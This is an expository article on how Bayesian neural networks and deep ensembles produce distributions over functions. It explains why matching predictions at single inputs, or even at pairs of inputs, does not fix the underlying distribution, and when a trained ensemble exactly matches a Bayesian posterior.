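# Bayesian and deterministic neural network ensembles: what matching predictive distributions show about the functions behind them

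## Two ways to obtain a distribution over functions

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the function's outputs fit a collection of examples, and the trained network then gives predictions for new inputs. Bayesian neural networks and deterministic ensembles are two methods for judging how uncertain those predictions are. Both use many networks that fit the same examples, and both treat disagreement among the networks as a sign of what the examples do not determine. Each method produces a distribution over functions, meaning a probability distribution from which each draw is a whole function, with an output for every possible input. The two methods obtain their distributions by very different procedures, and researchers usually compare the results one input at a time.

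### One dataset, many functions

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) includes a regression problem, in which a network predicts a number, with 20 data points. Each output is the cube of the input plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3. A network trained only on these points could fit them closely with a cubic curve, a curve that flattens out just beyond the last point, or one that makes a detour in the gap between two neighbouring points.

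*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) explains that a finite set of observations is compatible with infinitely many general rules, so something besides the data has to select among them. In a neural network, the architecture and training procedure do this through built-in preferences, called inductive bias. These preferences rule out many odd functions but seldom leave only one. Wilson (2019) points out in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* that many more functions remain consistent with the observations as one moves away from them.

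Ordinary training conceals all of this, because it minimises the squared error on the 20 points, stops at one setting of the weights and so yields one curve, which looks just as definite far from the data as among them. Training each network to output a variance as well as a mean, as Lakshminarayanan and colleagues did, helps only in part. The network can then learn how widely the points scatter around the curve, but far from the data its predicted variance is an extrapolation by the same single function, and there are no training points there to check it against. In *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, Wilson and Izmailov (2020) blame the overconfidence of neural networks on this choice of one model among many, since it discards the uncertainty at the inputs where the other models would have disagreed.

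The choice can also depend on arbitrary details of training, such as the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports experiments that varied such details. The resulting predictors scored equally well on ordinary test data but behaved differently in stress tests, which probe properties that matter in practical use. Someone with only one of these predictors could not have seen that difference.

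### The Bayesian route

The Bayesian approach keeps every setting of the weights $w$ and attaches a probability to each. It starts with a prior, $p(w)$, which is the distribution over the weights before any data are seen. A common choice is a Gaussian centred on zero. The architecture turns each draw of weights into a function, so a prior over weights implies a prior over functions. The simplest example in Wilson and Izmailov is the line $f(x) = w_0 + w_1 x$ with a Gaussian prior on both constants. Every draw is a straight line, and only the slope and intercept vary. With a neural network instead of a line, the draws are curves of many shapes. Different weights can also give the same function, for instance when two hidden units swap places along with their connections. Predictions depend only on the function, which is why Wilson argues that the prior over functions is the one that matters.

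Next comes the likelihood, $p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)$, the probability of the observed data $\mathcal{D}$ if the weights $w$ were right. With Gaussian noise of a fixed size, the logarithm of the likelihood is the squared error with its sign reversed, up to a scale factor and an added constant. A curve that runs close to the 20 points therefore has a high likelihood, and one that misses several of them by much more than 3 has a very low one. Bayes' rule multiplies prior and likelihood:

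$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\, p(w)$$

The result is the posterior, the distribution over weights given the data. A Bayesian neural network is one whose weights follow this posterior. Curves that miss the points lose nearly all their probability, while curves that fit equally well keep their relative probabilities from the prior. The cubic and the curve that flattens out after the last point can both remain probable.

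To predict the outcome $y$ at a new input $x$, one averages over the posterior:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw$$

Here $p(y \mid x, w)$ is the outcome distribution that one particular network predicts, and the integral weights each network's prediction by its posterior probability. The left-hand side is the averaged prediction. The integral has no closed form for a neural network, which may have millions of weights, so in practice one draws $M$ sets of weights from the posterior and takes a plain average:

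$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) \approx \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, w_m), \qquad w_m \sim p(w \mid \mathcal{D})$$

Drawing from the posterior is the hard part, and the main methods differ in how they approximate it. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) uses gradients from the full dataset to move through the space of weights, and its draws follow the true posterior if it runs for long enough. Stochastic-gradient sampling saves time by computing the gradients on small random batches of data, but it usually leaves out the accept-or-reject step that corrects HMC's numerical errors, and the batch noise distorts the distribution it samples from. Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions, often Gaussians that treat every weight as independent, and searches it for the closest match to the posterior. Monte Carlo dropout trains one network while randomly switching off some of its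 units and keeps doing so at prediction time, so each pass runs through a slightly different network.

HMC is the reference for the other methods, but few people use it for anything else because it requires so much computation. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC on 512 TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips, and still needed about an hour per sample on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. Their 720 samples took the equivalent of 50 million passes through the training data, compared with 25,000 for a 50-network ensemble on the same task.

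### The ensemble route

The idea of combining several networks is older than deep learning. Hoffmann and Elster (2021), in *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective*, trace it to the twentieth century, when researchers used groups of networks to improve accuracy and to account for uncertainty about the model. The modern form dates from December 2016, when Lakshminarayanan and colleagues at DeepMind posted the proposal that appeared at NIPS the following year. They regarded Bayesian neural networks as the state of the art in predictive uncertainty, but objected that these require significant changes to training and a great deal of computation, and proposed an alternative that needs almost no new techniques.

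One fixes an architecture and a dataset and trains the network several times over, five by default. Each run starts from its own random weights and goes through the data in its own random order, but every run uses the whole dataset. An older technique, bagging, gives each network a random resample of the data. Such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct data points, and in their experiments bagging made the results worse. The training criterion is a proper scoring rule, a score that is best on average when the predicted distribution equals the true one; the log-likelihood is an example. They also tried adding adversarial examples, inputs with a slight alteration in a direction likely to increase the network's error, which helped on some datasets and made little difference on others. When the runs have finished, the ensemble's prediction is an equal-weight average over the trained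 weights $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_M$:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, \theta_m)$$

On the 20-point problem, combining five networks improved the uncertainty estimates most at inputs far from the data. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using five networks instead of one cut the error rate from 22.2% to 19.1%, but using ten cut it only to 18.7%. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also gave images of letters to networks trained on handwritten digits, so no confident answer could be right. The averaged prediction became less certain as the ensemble grew, as it should. They called the method non-Bayesian, a label that Wilson and others have disputed.

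Repeating a training run on the same data gives a different function because the loss, the quantity that training minimises, has many separate low regions, or basins, in the space of weights. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) explains that different starting points generally lead to different results. The order of the data also affects the outcome, because training proceeds in small batches. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) compared networks by their predictions and found that separate random starts reached entirely different modes, or clusters of similar functions. Functions from along a single training run stayed within one cluster, even when their weights had moved a long way. According to *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024), researchers commonly credit the success of deep ensembles, which combine networks trained from separate random starts,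 to the variety among their functions.

The ensemble route defines a distribution over functions without stating it in a formula. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as the distribution that randomised training induces. Each training run on the dataset starts from random weights, takes the data in a random order, and produces one set of trained weights. Infinitely many runs would give a distribution over weights, and hence over functions, though its density might be impossible to calculate. A five-network ensemble is five draws from this distribution. Hoffmann and Elster write the finite ensemble as a set of equal point masses, with a fifth of the probability on each trained network.

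"Deterministic" describes the trained members of an ensemble. Training involves a lot of randomness, but once it ends each network's weights are fixed, so it always gives the same output for the same input. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, class ensemble members as "deterministic at inference", in contrast with methods that sample from an approximate posterior for every prediction. The word also appears in the names of quite different techniques. Deterministic uncertainty quantification, for example, uses a single network and computes uncertainty from the distance between the network's internal representation of an input and the centre of each class. This gives an uncertainty score for each input in a single pass, but because the method produces only one function, there is no collection of sampled functions to compare with a Bayesian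 posterior.

### Members, averaged predictions and spread

Both methods average their networks' predictions in the same way. In theory the Bayesian average weights each network by its posterior probability, but in practice, as *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) notes, the sampled predictions all get equal weight. The posterior already determines how likely each network is to be sampled. The same terms therefore apply to both methods. A member is one function from either distribution, either one posterior sample or one trained network of an ensemble. The averaged prediction is the outcome distribution obtained by averaging the members' predictions at one input. The member spread is how much the members' outputs differ at that input, for example their variance.

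Two kinds of uncertainty enter the averaged prediction. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness in the outcome that would remain even if one knew the right function, such as the noise in the 20-point problem. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which function is right, and more data could reduce it. In regression the law of total variance separates the two. If member $m$ predicts a mean $\mu_m(x)$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2(x)$, and $\bar{\mu}(x)$ is the average of the means, then the variance of the averaged prediction is

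$$\mathrm{Var}[y \mid x] = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma_m^2(x) + \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \bigl(\mu_m(x) - \bar{\mu}(x)\bigr)^2$$

The left-hand sum averages the members' predicted noise and estimates the aleatoric part. The right-hand sum measures the spread among the members and estimates the epistemic part.

Suppose that the 20 training inputs lie between −4 and 4, and that three members all correctly predict a noise variance of 9. At $x = 2$ the true curve has height 8, and the members' means are 7, 8 and 9. The spread of the means is $(1 + 0 + 1)/3 \approx 0.67$ and the total variance is 9.67, nearly all of it noise. At $x = 6$, well outside the data, the true height is 216 and the members' means are 150, 180 and 240. Their average is 190, the spread is $(1600 + 100 + 2500)/3 = 1400$, and the total variance is 1409, nearly all of it disagreement between the members. The averaged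 prediction has a standard deviation of about 37.5, so the true height lies within one standard deviation of its mean. The lowest member alone would have predicted 150 with a standard deviation of 3, and the true height would have been 22 standard deviations away.

Classification has a counterpart based on entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. In the standard version, given by Gillis and Trappenberg, the average entropy of the members' own predictions is subtracted from the entropy of the averaged prediction. Suppose two members each give a photograph equal chances of showing a cat or a dog. The difference is zero because none of the uncertainty comes from disagreement between the members. If one member instead gives the cat 90% and the other gives the dog 90%, the difference is 0.53 bits because most of the uncertainty now comes from disagreement. The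 averaged prediction is 50–50 in both cases, so comparing averaged predictions alone would not distinguish them.

The distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty is less clear than these formulas suggest. The uncertainty in a coin toss is normally called aleatoric, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance, and the uncertainty would then be epistemic. The label depends on the model one adopts, and *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) adds that researchers use the two terms in different ways. More data also helps only if it bears on the functions in dispute. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case with an unknown that has two equally likely values, where no amount of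 data of the kind met in deployment reduces the uncertainty about it, but one observation from a different source removes it entirely. These points do not change how the member spread, the quantity people actually compute, is calculated.

Both routes remain in use, sometimes together. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) describes experiments with ensembles of independently trained networks and with Bayesian sampling chains that start from each ensemble member. On a given problem, the two routes may give similar average predictions at every input tested, and possibly a similar spread among members. But the average and spread are computed separately at each input, while each member is a function of all inputs, so the two routes may still have found different distributions over functions.

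## What distributions at single inputs determine and what they leave open

Agreement between two methods' predictions can be as weak as picking the same most likely class for every input, or as strong as assigning the same joint distribution to the function values at any finite set of inputs. Most comparisons between Bayesian neural networks and ensembles fall between these extremes, so it matters which kinds of agreement imply which others.

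Write $f$ for a member and $f(x)$ for its output at the input $x$, which may be a number or a list of class probabilities. The kinds of agreement then form a ladder, with the weakest at the top of this table:

| Kind of match | What has to be equal |
|---|---|
| Top class | the most likely class under the averaged prediction, at each $x$ |
| Averaged prediction | the members' average outcome distribution, at each $x$ |
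| Per-input distribution | the distribution of $f(x)$ across members, at each $x$ |
| Pairs | the joint distribution of $f(x)$ and $f(x')$, for every two inputs |
| Every finite set | the joint distribution of $f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)$, for every $n$ and every choice of inputs |

A match in one row guarantees a match in all the rows above it. Ignoring one value in the joint distribution for a pair of inputs gives the distribution at the other input. Averaging over that distribution gives the averaged prediction, and the class with the largest probability there is the top class.

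None of these implications holds in reverse. The failure between the first two rows is easy to see, since one method can give a photograph a 51% chance of showing a cat while another gives it 99%, and both will answer "cat". The failures in later rows are less obvious because the two methods can match on everything researchers normally measure.

### What averaging loses

Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural Testbed*, illustrate the loss from averaging with two coins. The first coin is fair, and everyone knows it. The second coin lands heads every time or tails every time, and nobody knows which, so the two possibilities get equal probability. The predictions for one flip are identical:

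| One flip | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One-way coin | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The predictions for two flips of the same coin are not:

| Two flips | Heads, heads | Heads, tails | Tails, heads | Tails, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| One-way coin | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Each coin represents one input, and each member assigns it a probability of heads, $p$. For the fair coin, every member has $p = 0.5$. For the one-way coin, half the members have $p = 0$ and the other half have $p = 1$. The averaged prediction for one flip is the mean of $p$, $\mathbb{E}[p]$, which is 0.5 for both coins.

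The two-flip table comes from a different calculation. Within a single member the flips are independent, so that member's probability of two heads is $p^2$, and the average over members is $\mathbb{E}[p^2]$. With $M$ members and $\tau$ outcomes to predict together, the general formula is

$$p(y_1, \dots, y_\tau \mid x_1, \dots, x_\tau) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \prod_{t=1}^{\tau} p(y_t \mid x_t, w_m)$$

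where $w_m$ are the weights of member $m$. The number $\tau$ is the order of the prediction. The multiplication has to come before the averaging. Someone who averages first and multiplies afterwards gets 0.25 in every cell for both coins, and the difference between them is gone. A single conventional network has no choice about this. As Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, point out, it can only multiply its separate predictions together, which treats all outcomes as independent.

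Repeated outcomes at one input reveal more because each extra repetition adds a moment of the distribution of $p$, the average of a higher power of $p$. The probability of $k$ heads in a row is $\mathbb{E}[p^k]$. One flip gives the mean, and two flips also give the variance, since $\mathrm{Var}(p) = \mathbb{E}[p^2] - \mathbb{E}[p]^2$. The variance is $0.25 - 0.25 = 0$ for the fair coin and $0.5 - 0.25 = 0.25$ for the one-way coin, the largest variance a probability can have. Mixed sequences add no information because their probabilities follow from the same moments. The probability of heads and then tails, for example, is $\mathbb{E}[p] - \mathbb{E}[p^2]$.

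Two flips are not always enough to tell two methods apart. Suppose that half of one method's members have $p = 1/4$ and half have $p = 3/4$. In a second method, one member in eight has $p = 0$, one in eight has $p = 1$, and the rest have $p = 1/2$. Both distributions have mean 1/2 and variance 1/16, and their third moments are equal too, so the two methods make the same predictions for one, two or three flips. Their predictions differ slightly for four flips, where the probability of four heads is 41/256 under the first method and 44/256 under the second. The complete list of moments determines the distribution of a quantity that stays between 0 and 1, but the first few moments may not.

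In regression, two measurements at the same input can likewise separate the variation across members from the noise. If both measurements are the same member's $f(x)$ plus independent noise, their covariance equals the variance of $f(x)$ across members, because the noise contributes nothing to it.

When we compare two methods on a computer, we can read the members' probabilities directly, so we don't need repeated draws. We do need them when we compare a model with the world. In *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) consider a large set of X-ray scans for which a model gives a 50% chance that the patient needs a cast. Perhaps every scan is ambiguous, or perhaps half clearly call for a cast and half clearly do not. With one label per scan, the labels divide evenly in either case, so a model that cannot tell the scans apart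 cannot distinguish the two cases. With independent labels from two doctors for each scan, all four combinations are equally common if the scans are ambiguous, but the doctors always agree if the scans are clear.

Ahdritz and colleagues proved that $k$ independent labels per input are enough to recover the first $k$ moments of the distribution of true probabilities within such a set. For two classes, the distribution of label fractions lies within $1/\sqrt{k}$ of the distribution of true probabilities, by a standard measure of distance. Halving that bound takes four times as many labels, so learning the shape of the distribution takes many labels per input, while two are enough for its variance. Some outcomes, such as the course of a patient's illness, happen only once, so a second label cannot be collected.

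If the true probability at an input is exactly 1/2, two labels will be both negative a quarter of the time, split half the time, and both positive a quarter of the time. Someone who mistook the fractions of positive labels (0, 1/2 and 1) for the probabilities held by different members would see disagreement where there is none. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes label fractions from probabilities by using simulated worlds in which the class probabilities are known exactly. The same predictor can then be scored against both the distribution of label fractions and the distribution of the probabilities themselves.

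*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) proposes training models to predict pairs of responses, because a prediction of one response does not separate noise in the response from the model's lack of knowledge. Pairs of outcomes at the same input help infer the per-input distribution from the averaged prediction, but they contain no information about how the function's values at different inputs are related.

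### The same distribution at every input

Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be independent standard normals, meaning draws from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. They give three distributions over functions of a number $x$:

- waves, $f(x) = a\cos x + b\sin x$
- constants, $f(x) = c$
- scatter, where $f(x)$ is a fresh standard normal at each input, independent of all the others.

The constants and the scatter are standard normal at every input by construction. For the waves, $a\cos x$ has variance $\cos^2 x$ and $b\sin x$ has variance $\sin^2 x$. These add up to 1, and a sum of independent Gaussians is Gaussian, so the waves are also standard normal at every input.

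All three therefore have exactly the same averaged prediction, member spread and quantiles at every input, and the same value of anything else calculated from the members' outputs at a single input. A researcher who compared them one input at a time could not tell them apart, however many inputs they checked.

Yet a draw from the first is a smooth oscillation, a draw from the second is a flat line, and a draw from the third is a jumble. What differs is how the values at two inputs go together. For the waves, the covariance between the values at $x$ and $x'$ is

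$$\cos x \cos x' + \sin x \sin x' = \cos(x - x')$$

and because both variances are 1, this is also the correlation. For the constants the correlation is 1, and for the scatter it is 0 at any two different inputs.

The correlations determine what an observation at one input implies about the function's values at other inputs. Suppose we measure $f(0)$ without error and get 1. For the waves, $f(0) = a$, so $a$ must be 1, and since $\cos\pi = -1$ and $\sin\pi = 0$, $f(\pi)$ must be $-1$. For the constants, $f(\pi)$ must be 1. For the scatter, the measurement gives no information about the value at any other input.

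| Distribution over functions | Correlation between $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ | Prediction at $x = \pi$ after observing $f(0) = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Waves | $\cos(x - x')$ | exactly $-1$ |
| Constants | 1 | exactly 1 |
| Scatter | 0 | standard normal, as before |

So after one observation, two of the three previously identical predictions become certain and contradict each other, while the third is unchanged. This result depends on the input. After the same observation, the waves at a general input $x$ have mean $\cos x$ and variance $\sin^2 x$. At $x = \pi/2$ this is again a standard normal, so the waves and the scatter still agree there.

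Even without new data, the three cases differ on questions that involve more than one input. The sum $f(0) + f(\pi)$ is always zero for the waves, while its variance is 4 for the constants and 2 for the scatter. The chance that the function rises above 2 somewhere also differs. For the constants, it is the chance that $c$ exceeds 2, about 2.3%. For the waves, it is the chance that the height $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$ exceeds 2, which is $e^{-2}$, or about 13.5%. For the scatter, it is already about 90% over a list of 100 inputs. At any single input chosen in advance, the chance is about 2.3% in all three cases.

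The example resembles real models. A network produces the waves if its two hidden units compute $\cos x$ and $\sin x$ and its output weights are $a$ and $b$. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2022) uses a version of the example for logistic regression, the standard linear model for two classes. Each function has a vector $\phi$ of standard normal weights, and the log-odds of the first class at an input vector $x$ are proportional to $\phi \cdot x$. If the inputs lie on a circle, $x = (\cos t, \sin t)$, then $\phi \cdot x = \phi_1 \cos t + \phi_2 \sin t$, so the log-odds are proportional to the waves.

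Osband and colleagues compare the correct distribution with two cruder predictors. The first predicts 50% for every outcome and treats the outcomes as independent, so its averaged prediction is right but its members don't differ. The second draws one standard normal $\lambda$ and uses $\lambda$ times the length of $x$ in place of $\phi \cdot x$. The length is always 1 on the circle, so each draw gives a constant function. This predictor has the right distribution at every input and correctly predicts any number of repeated outcomes there. It fails at pairs of opposite inputs, $x$ and $-x$, because the true log-odds always have opposite signs and the predictor makes them equal. Tests that score predictions at several inputs together can expose such errors, and *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) showed that a broad class of decisions depends on accurate joint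 predictions.

### When pairs agree and triples do not

Comparing every pair of inputs would have separated the waves from the constants and the scatter. It does not settle the matter in general. Toss two fair coins and record each as a sign, $+1$ or $-1$. Let the values of a function at the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the two signs, and let its value at $x_3$ be their product. Only four patterns can occur, each with probability 1/4:

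| $f(x_1)$ | $f(x_2)$ | $f(x_3) = f(x_1)f(x_2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $+1$ | $+1$ | $+1$ |
| $+1$ | $-1$ | $-1$ |
| $-1$ | $+1$ | $-1$ |
| $-1$ | $-1$ | $+1$ |

Any two columns contain each combination of signs exactly once, so every pair of values behaves like two independent fair coins. A second distribution, in which all three signs are independent, matches the first at each input and for every pair, so the correlations also match (all are zero). But any two values determine the third under the first distribution, whereas they give no information about it under the second. All three values are $-1$ in one draw out of eight under the second distribution and never under the first.

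Nor does it help to stop at triples, or at any other fixed number. Parthasarathy (2012), in *Partially Gaussian Stationary Stochastic Processes in Discrete Time*, gives a formula that works for any $k$. Take the density of $k$ independent standard normals and multiply it by

$$1 + x_1 x_2 \cdots x_k\, e^{-\frac{1}{2}(x_1^2 + \dots + x_k^2)}$$

This factor is always positive because the second term is always smaller than 1 in absolute value. Integrating over any one of the values gives the distribution of the other $k - 1$. The second term changes sign with the integrated variable, so its positive and negative halves cancel, leaving the density of $k - 1$ independent standard normals. Comparing up to $k - 1$ inputs at a time would therefore show no difference from independent values, and only a comparison of all $k$ together would show one. For $k = 3$ the difference is mild, with the product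 of the three values positive in about 53% of draws, compared with 50% for independent values.

Such cases exist even when the functions are continuous. Parthasarathy cites a result by Föllmer, Wu and Yor about Brownian motion, the standard model of a continuous random path. For every $k$, there are continuous, non-Gaussian processes that have the same joint distribution as Brownian motion at any $k$ times. *On stochastic calculus related to financial assets without semimartingales* (2011) calls such a process a "weak Brownian motion of order $k$".

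Pairs do suffice for one important family, Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution, meaning that every weighted sum of those values is Gaussian. Means and covariances fully specify a joint Gaussian, so, as *A guide to Brownian motion and related stochastic processes* (2018) states, the mean function and the covariance function together determine all the finite joint distributions. Each covariance involves only two inputs, so two Gaussian processes that match on every pair of inputs also match on every larger finite set. Osband and colleagues use this argument to defend tests built on pairs. The waves, the constants and the scatter are all Gaussian processes, which is why a table of correlations was enough to tell them apart completely.

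The condition is that *both* distributions are Gaussian processes, which requires more than Gaussian values at each input. In Parthasarathy's construction with $k = 3$, each value is Gaussian and each pair is jointly Gaussian, but the three values together are not. A finite ensemble never meets the condition unless its members are all identical, because five trained networks give at most five different values at an input, while a Gaussian with nonzero variance can take infinitely many. The posterior of a nonlinear network with finitely many units is not generally Gaussian either.

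Osband and colleagues expect a method that predicts every pair well to predict triples well too on most problems, but they warn that methods can be designed to do very well on pairs and very badly on larger sets. The sign example needed such a designed rule, in which the third value depends on the first two only through their product. The mathematics gives no reason to think that ordinary training often produces such rules. Still, a match on pairs is evidence about triples only given some further assumption, stated or not, about the functions.

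### The match that fixes the distribution over functions

The bottom row of the ladder determines the distribution over functions. If two distributions over functions give the same joint distribution for $f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)$, for every $n$ and every choice of inputs, they are the same distribution. Probability theorists call these joint distributions the finite-dimensional distributions, and the result is a standard theorem. *Building Infinite Processes from Finite-Dimensional Distributions*, a chapter of lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, contains a short proof. *Finite-dimensional distributions of a stochastic process*, part of Mathlib, the mathematical library for the proof checker Lean, contains a computer-checked proof.

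The proof starts from events that concern finitely many inputs, such as "$f(0)$ is positive and $f(3)$ is below 2". By assumption, the two distributions give every such event the same probability. If they agree on an event, they also agree on its opposite, since the two probabilities add up to 1. If they agree on each event in a growing sequence, they agree on the limit. If two events each concern finitely many inputs, so does the event that both occur. By a theorem of Dynkin's, the two distributions therefore agree on every event that can be built from the original ones in countably many steps.

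A companion theorem by Daniell and Kolmogorov gives conditions under which a distribution over functions exists. It starts from a proposed list of joint distributions, one for every finite set of inputs. Reordering the inputs must only reorder the values, and dropping an input from a set must give the distribution already listed for the smaller set. If the values also come from a reasonably well-behaved space, such as the real numbers or a finite set of classes, then some distribution over functions has exactly these joint distributions. This is how we know that the scatter exists, although nobody could write down a draw from it.

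The theorem about sameness does not cover every property of a function. Events built from finitely many inputs in countably many steps depend on at most countably many inputs, as Peled proves in *Notes on Sigma Algebras for Brownian Motion Course*, whereas continuity depends on uncountably many. *MATH 275D notes* (2025), from a course at UCLA, gives an example in which a random continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 is raised by 1 at a single point chosen uniformly at random. The chance that this point coincides with any input chosen in advance is zero, so the raised function has the same joint distribution as the original at every finite set of inputs, even though every draw of the raised function has a jump.

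Neural networks with the usual activation functions avoid this problem because they are continuous. Peled shows that a continuous function on an interval is determined by its values on a countable dense set, such as the fractions. The value at any other input is the limit of the values at fractions approaching it. The same reasoning applies to inputs with many coordinates. On a computer the problem hardly arises, since there are only finitely many possible inputs and a function is a very long list of outputs.

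In classification, we observe outcomes but not the probability $f(x)$ that a member assigns to a class. Joint predictions of outcomes still determine the distribution over functions, as long as inputs may repeat. With two classes, let $f(x)$ be a member's probability for the first class. The probability of getting that class $j$ times at $x$ and $k$ times at $x'$ is then the average of $f(x)^j f(x')^k$ over members. Together, these averages determine the joint distribution of $f(x)$ and $f(x')$, for the same reason that the coin's moments determined the distribution of $p$. If each input could appear only once, the prediction for $x$ and $x'$ would determine the average of $f(x)f(x')$ but not the variance of $f(x)$, which we would have to approach using inputs closer and closer to $x$.

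### Different weights, the same functions

Everything so far concerns functions, but a Bayesian neural network starts from a distribution over weights. Comparing that distribution directly with the weights of an ensemble would be a mistake, because different weights can give the same function, as they do when two hidden units swap places.

Such swaps alone give a layer of 100 units $100!$ equivalent arrangements, a number with 158 digits. Other changes are continuous. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling the unit's incoming weights and bias doubles its output, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the effect. In a classifier that uses softmax to turn scores into probabilities, adding the same number to every class's score doesn't change the probabilities.

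Two weight distributions can have no overlap and still give the same distribution over functions. The network $f(x) = v\max(0, ux)$, which has only two weights, is an example. In one distribution, $u$ is always 1 and $v$ is a standard normal. In the other, $u$ is always 1000 and $v$ is normal with mean zero and standard deviation 1/1000. No setting of the weights can occur under both. But under both, the output is zero for negative $x$ and $uvx$ for positive $x$, where $uv$ is a standard normal, so the two distributions over functions are identical.

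If two ensembles have the same architecture and the same distribution over weights, they also have the same distribution over functions. The converse does not hold, because two networks that are far apart in weight space can compute the same function. This is a reason to judge the variety within an ensemble by comparing its members' predictions, as Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan did.

In *Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband and colleagues define an epistemic neural network as one that takes a random index $z$ along with the ordinary input, so that each value of $z$ gives one function. They count such a network as equivalent to a Bayesian one if the two networks' outputs at any inputs $x_1, \dots, x_\tau$ have the same joint distribution, for every $\tau$. Matching distributions at single inputs is therefore not enough, but the weights need not match. They prove that every Bayesian neural network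 has an equivalent epistemic network, but that some epistemic networks have no Bayesian equivalent built on the same underlying network, because they include functions that the underlying network cannot produce.

### Inputs outside the test

The theorem requires a match on *every* finite set of inputs, but an experiment checks only a few such sets. Suppose an experiment compares the waves $a\cos x + b\sin x$ with a second distribution, $a\cos x + 100\,b\sin x$, at $x = 0, \pi, 2\pi$ and so on. The sine is zero at every multiple of $\pi$, so both functions equal $a$ or $-a$ at each tested input. The two distributions therefore match jointly and exactly at these inputs, however many the experiment includes. But at $x = \pi/2$, halfway between two tested inputs, the first has a standard deviation of 1 and the second has a standard deviation of 100.

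Any distribution over functions can be changed by adding a function that is zero at every tested input and arbitrary elsewhere, and the result passes the same test. CIFAR-10 images have 32 by 32 pixels with 256 levels for each of three colours, so the number of possible inputs has about 7,400 digits. The test set has 10,000 images. These form some 50 million pairs and 167 billion triples, so a complete joint comparison is out of reach even on the test images alone.

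A match on tested inputs does not by itself show that two methods match on other inputs, but researchers usually know more than that. If the test inputs are a random sample from the same source as future ones, and the two methods' predictions differ by no more than a tolerance chosen beforehand on all of 10,000 such inputs, one can be 95% confident that they exceed that tolerance on fewer than about 0.03% of inputs from this source. If the functions are known not to change quickly, a match at one input also carries over to nearby inputs. Neither argument extends far from the data, where many different functions still fit the training examples and uncertainty estimates are most needed.

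## When an ensemble of trained networks matches a Bayesian posterior

For some models, a proof about how training produces an ensemble's members shows that they are exact draws from a Bayesian posterior. Such a proof can cover every input, whereas a test covers only the inputs chosen for it. The proof requires strict conditions that ordinary deep ensembles do not meet, and researchers disagree about how much that matters.

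### A linear model with two weights

The model $f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ has two weights, which are independent standard normals under the prior. The only observation is a noiseless value of 2 at the input $(1, 0)$. Since $f(1,0) = w_1$, the posterior fixes $w_1$ at 2 and leaves $w_2$ as a standard normal.

Each member of an ensemble trained on the same observation starts at random weights $(a, b)$, and gradient descent reduces the loss $\frac{1}{2}(w_1 - 2)^2$. The loss does not contain $w_2$, so training moves $w_1$ to 2 and leaves $w_2$ at $b$. If the starting weights come from the prior, each trained member is an exact posterior draw, and the ensemble matches the posterior jointly at every finite set of inputs. The same holds when the observation constrains a combination of the weights, provided the prior is the same in every direction. Gradient descent moves the weights only in directions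 that change the fitted outputs, and with such a prior, Bayes' rule also leaves the distribution along the remaining directions unchanged.

The match depends on the starting distribution, which programmers usually choose to make training run smoothly rather than to express a belief about functions. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, the standard deviation of $f(0,1)$ is 0.1 across the trained members but 1 under the posterior. The ensemble still fits the observation perfectly and its mean prediction is still $2x_1$, so checking the fit and the mean would not uncover the error.

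Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, takes the ensemble further from the posterior. Adding the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$ to the loss gives $w_2$ a gradient, and training then moves $w_2$ towards zero. For $\lambda = 1/4$, training to convergence brings every member to $w_1 = 1.6$ and $w_2 = 0$, wherever it started. This point is the peak of the posterior for an observation with noise variance 1/4, so every member computes the most probable function and the ensemble has no spread. Stopping earlier preserves some spread, but how much depends on the stopping time.

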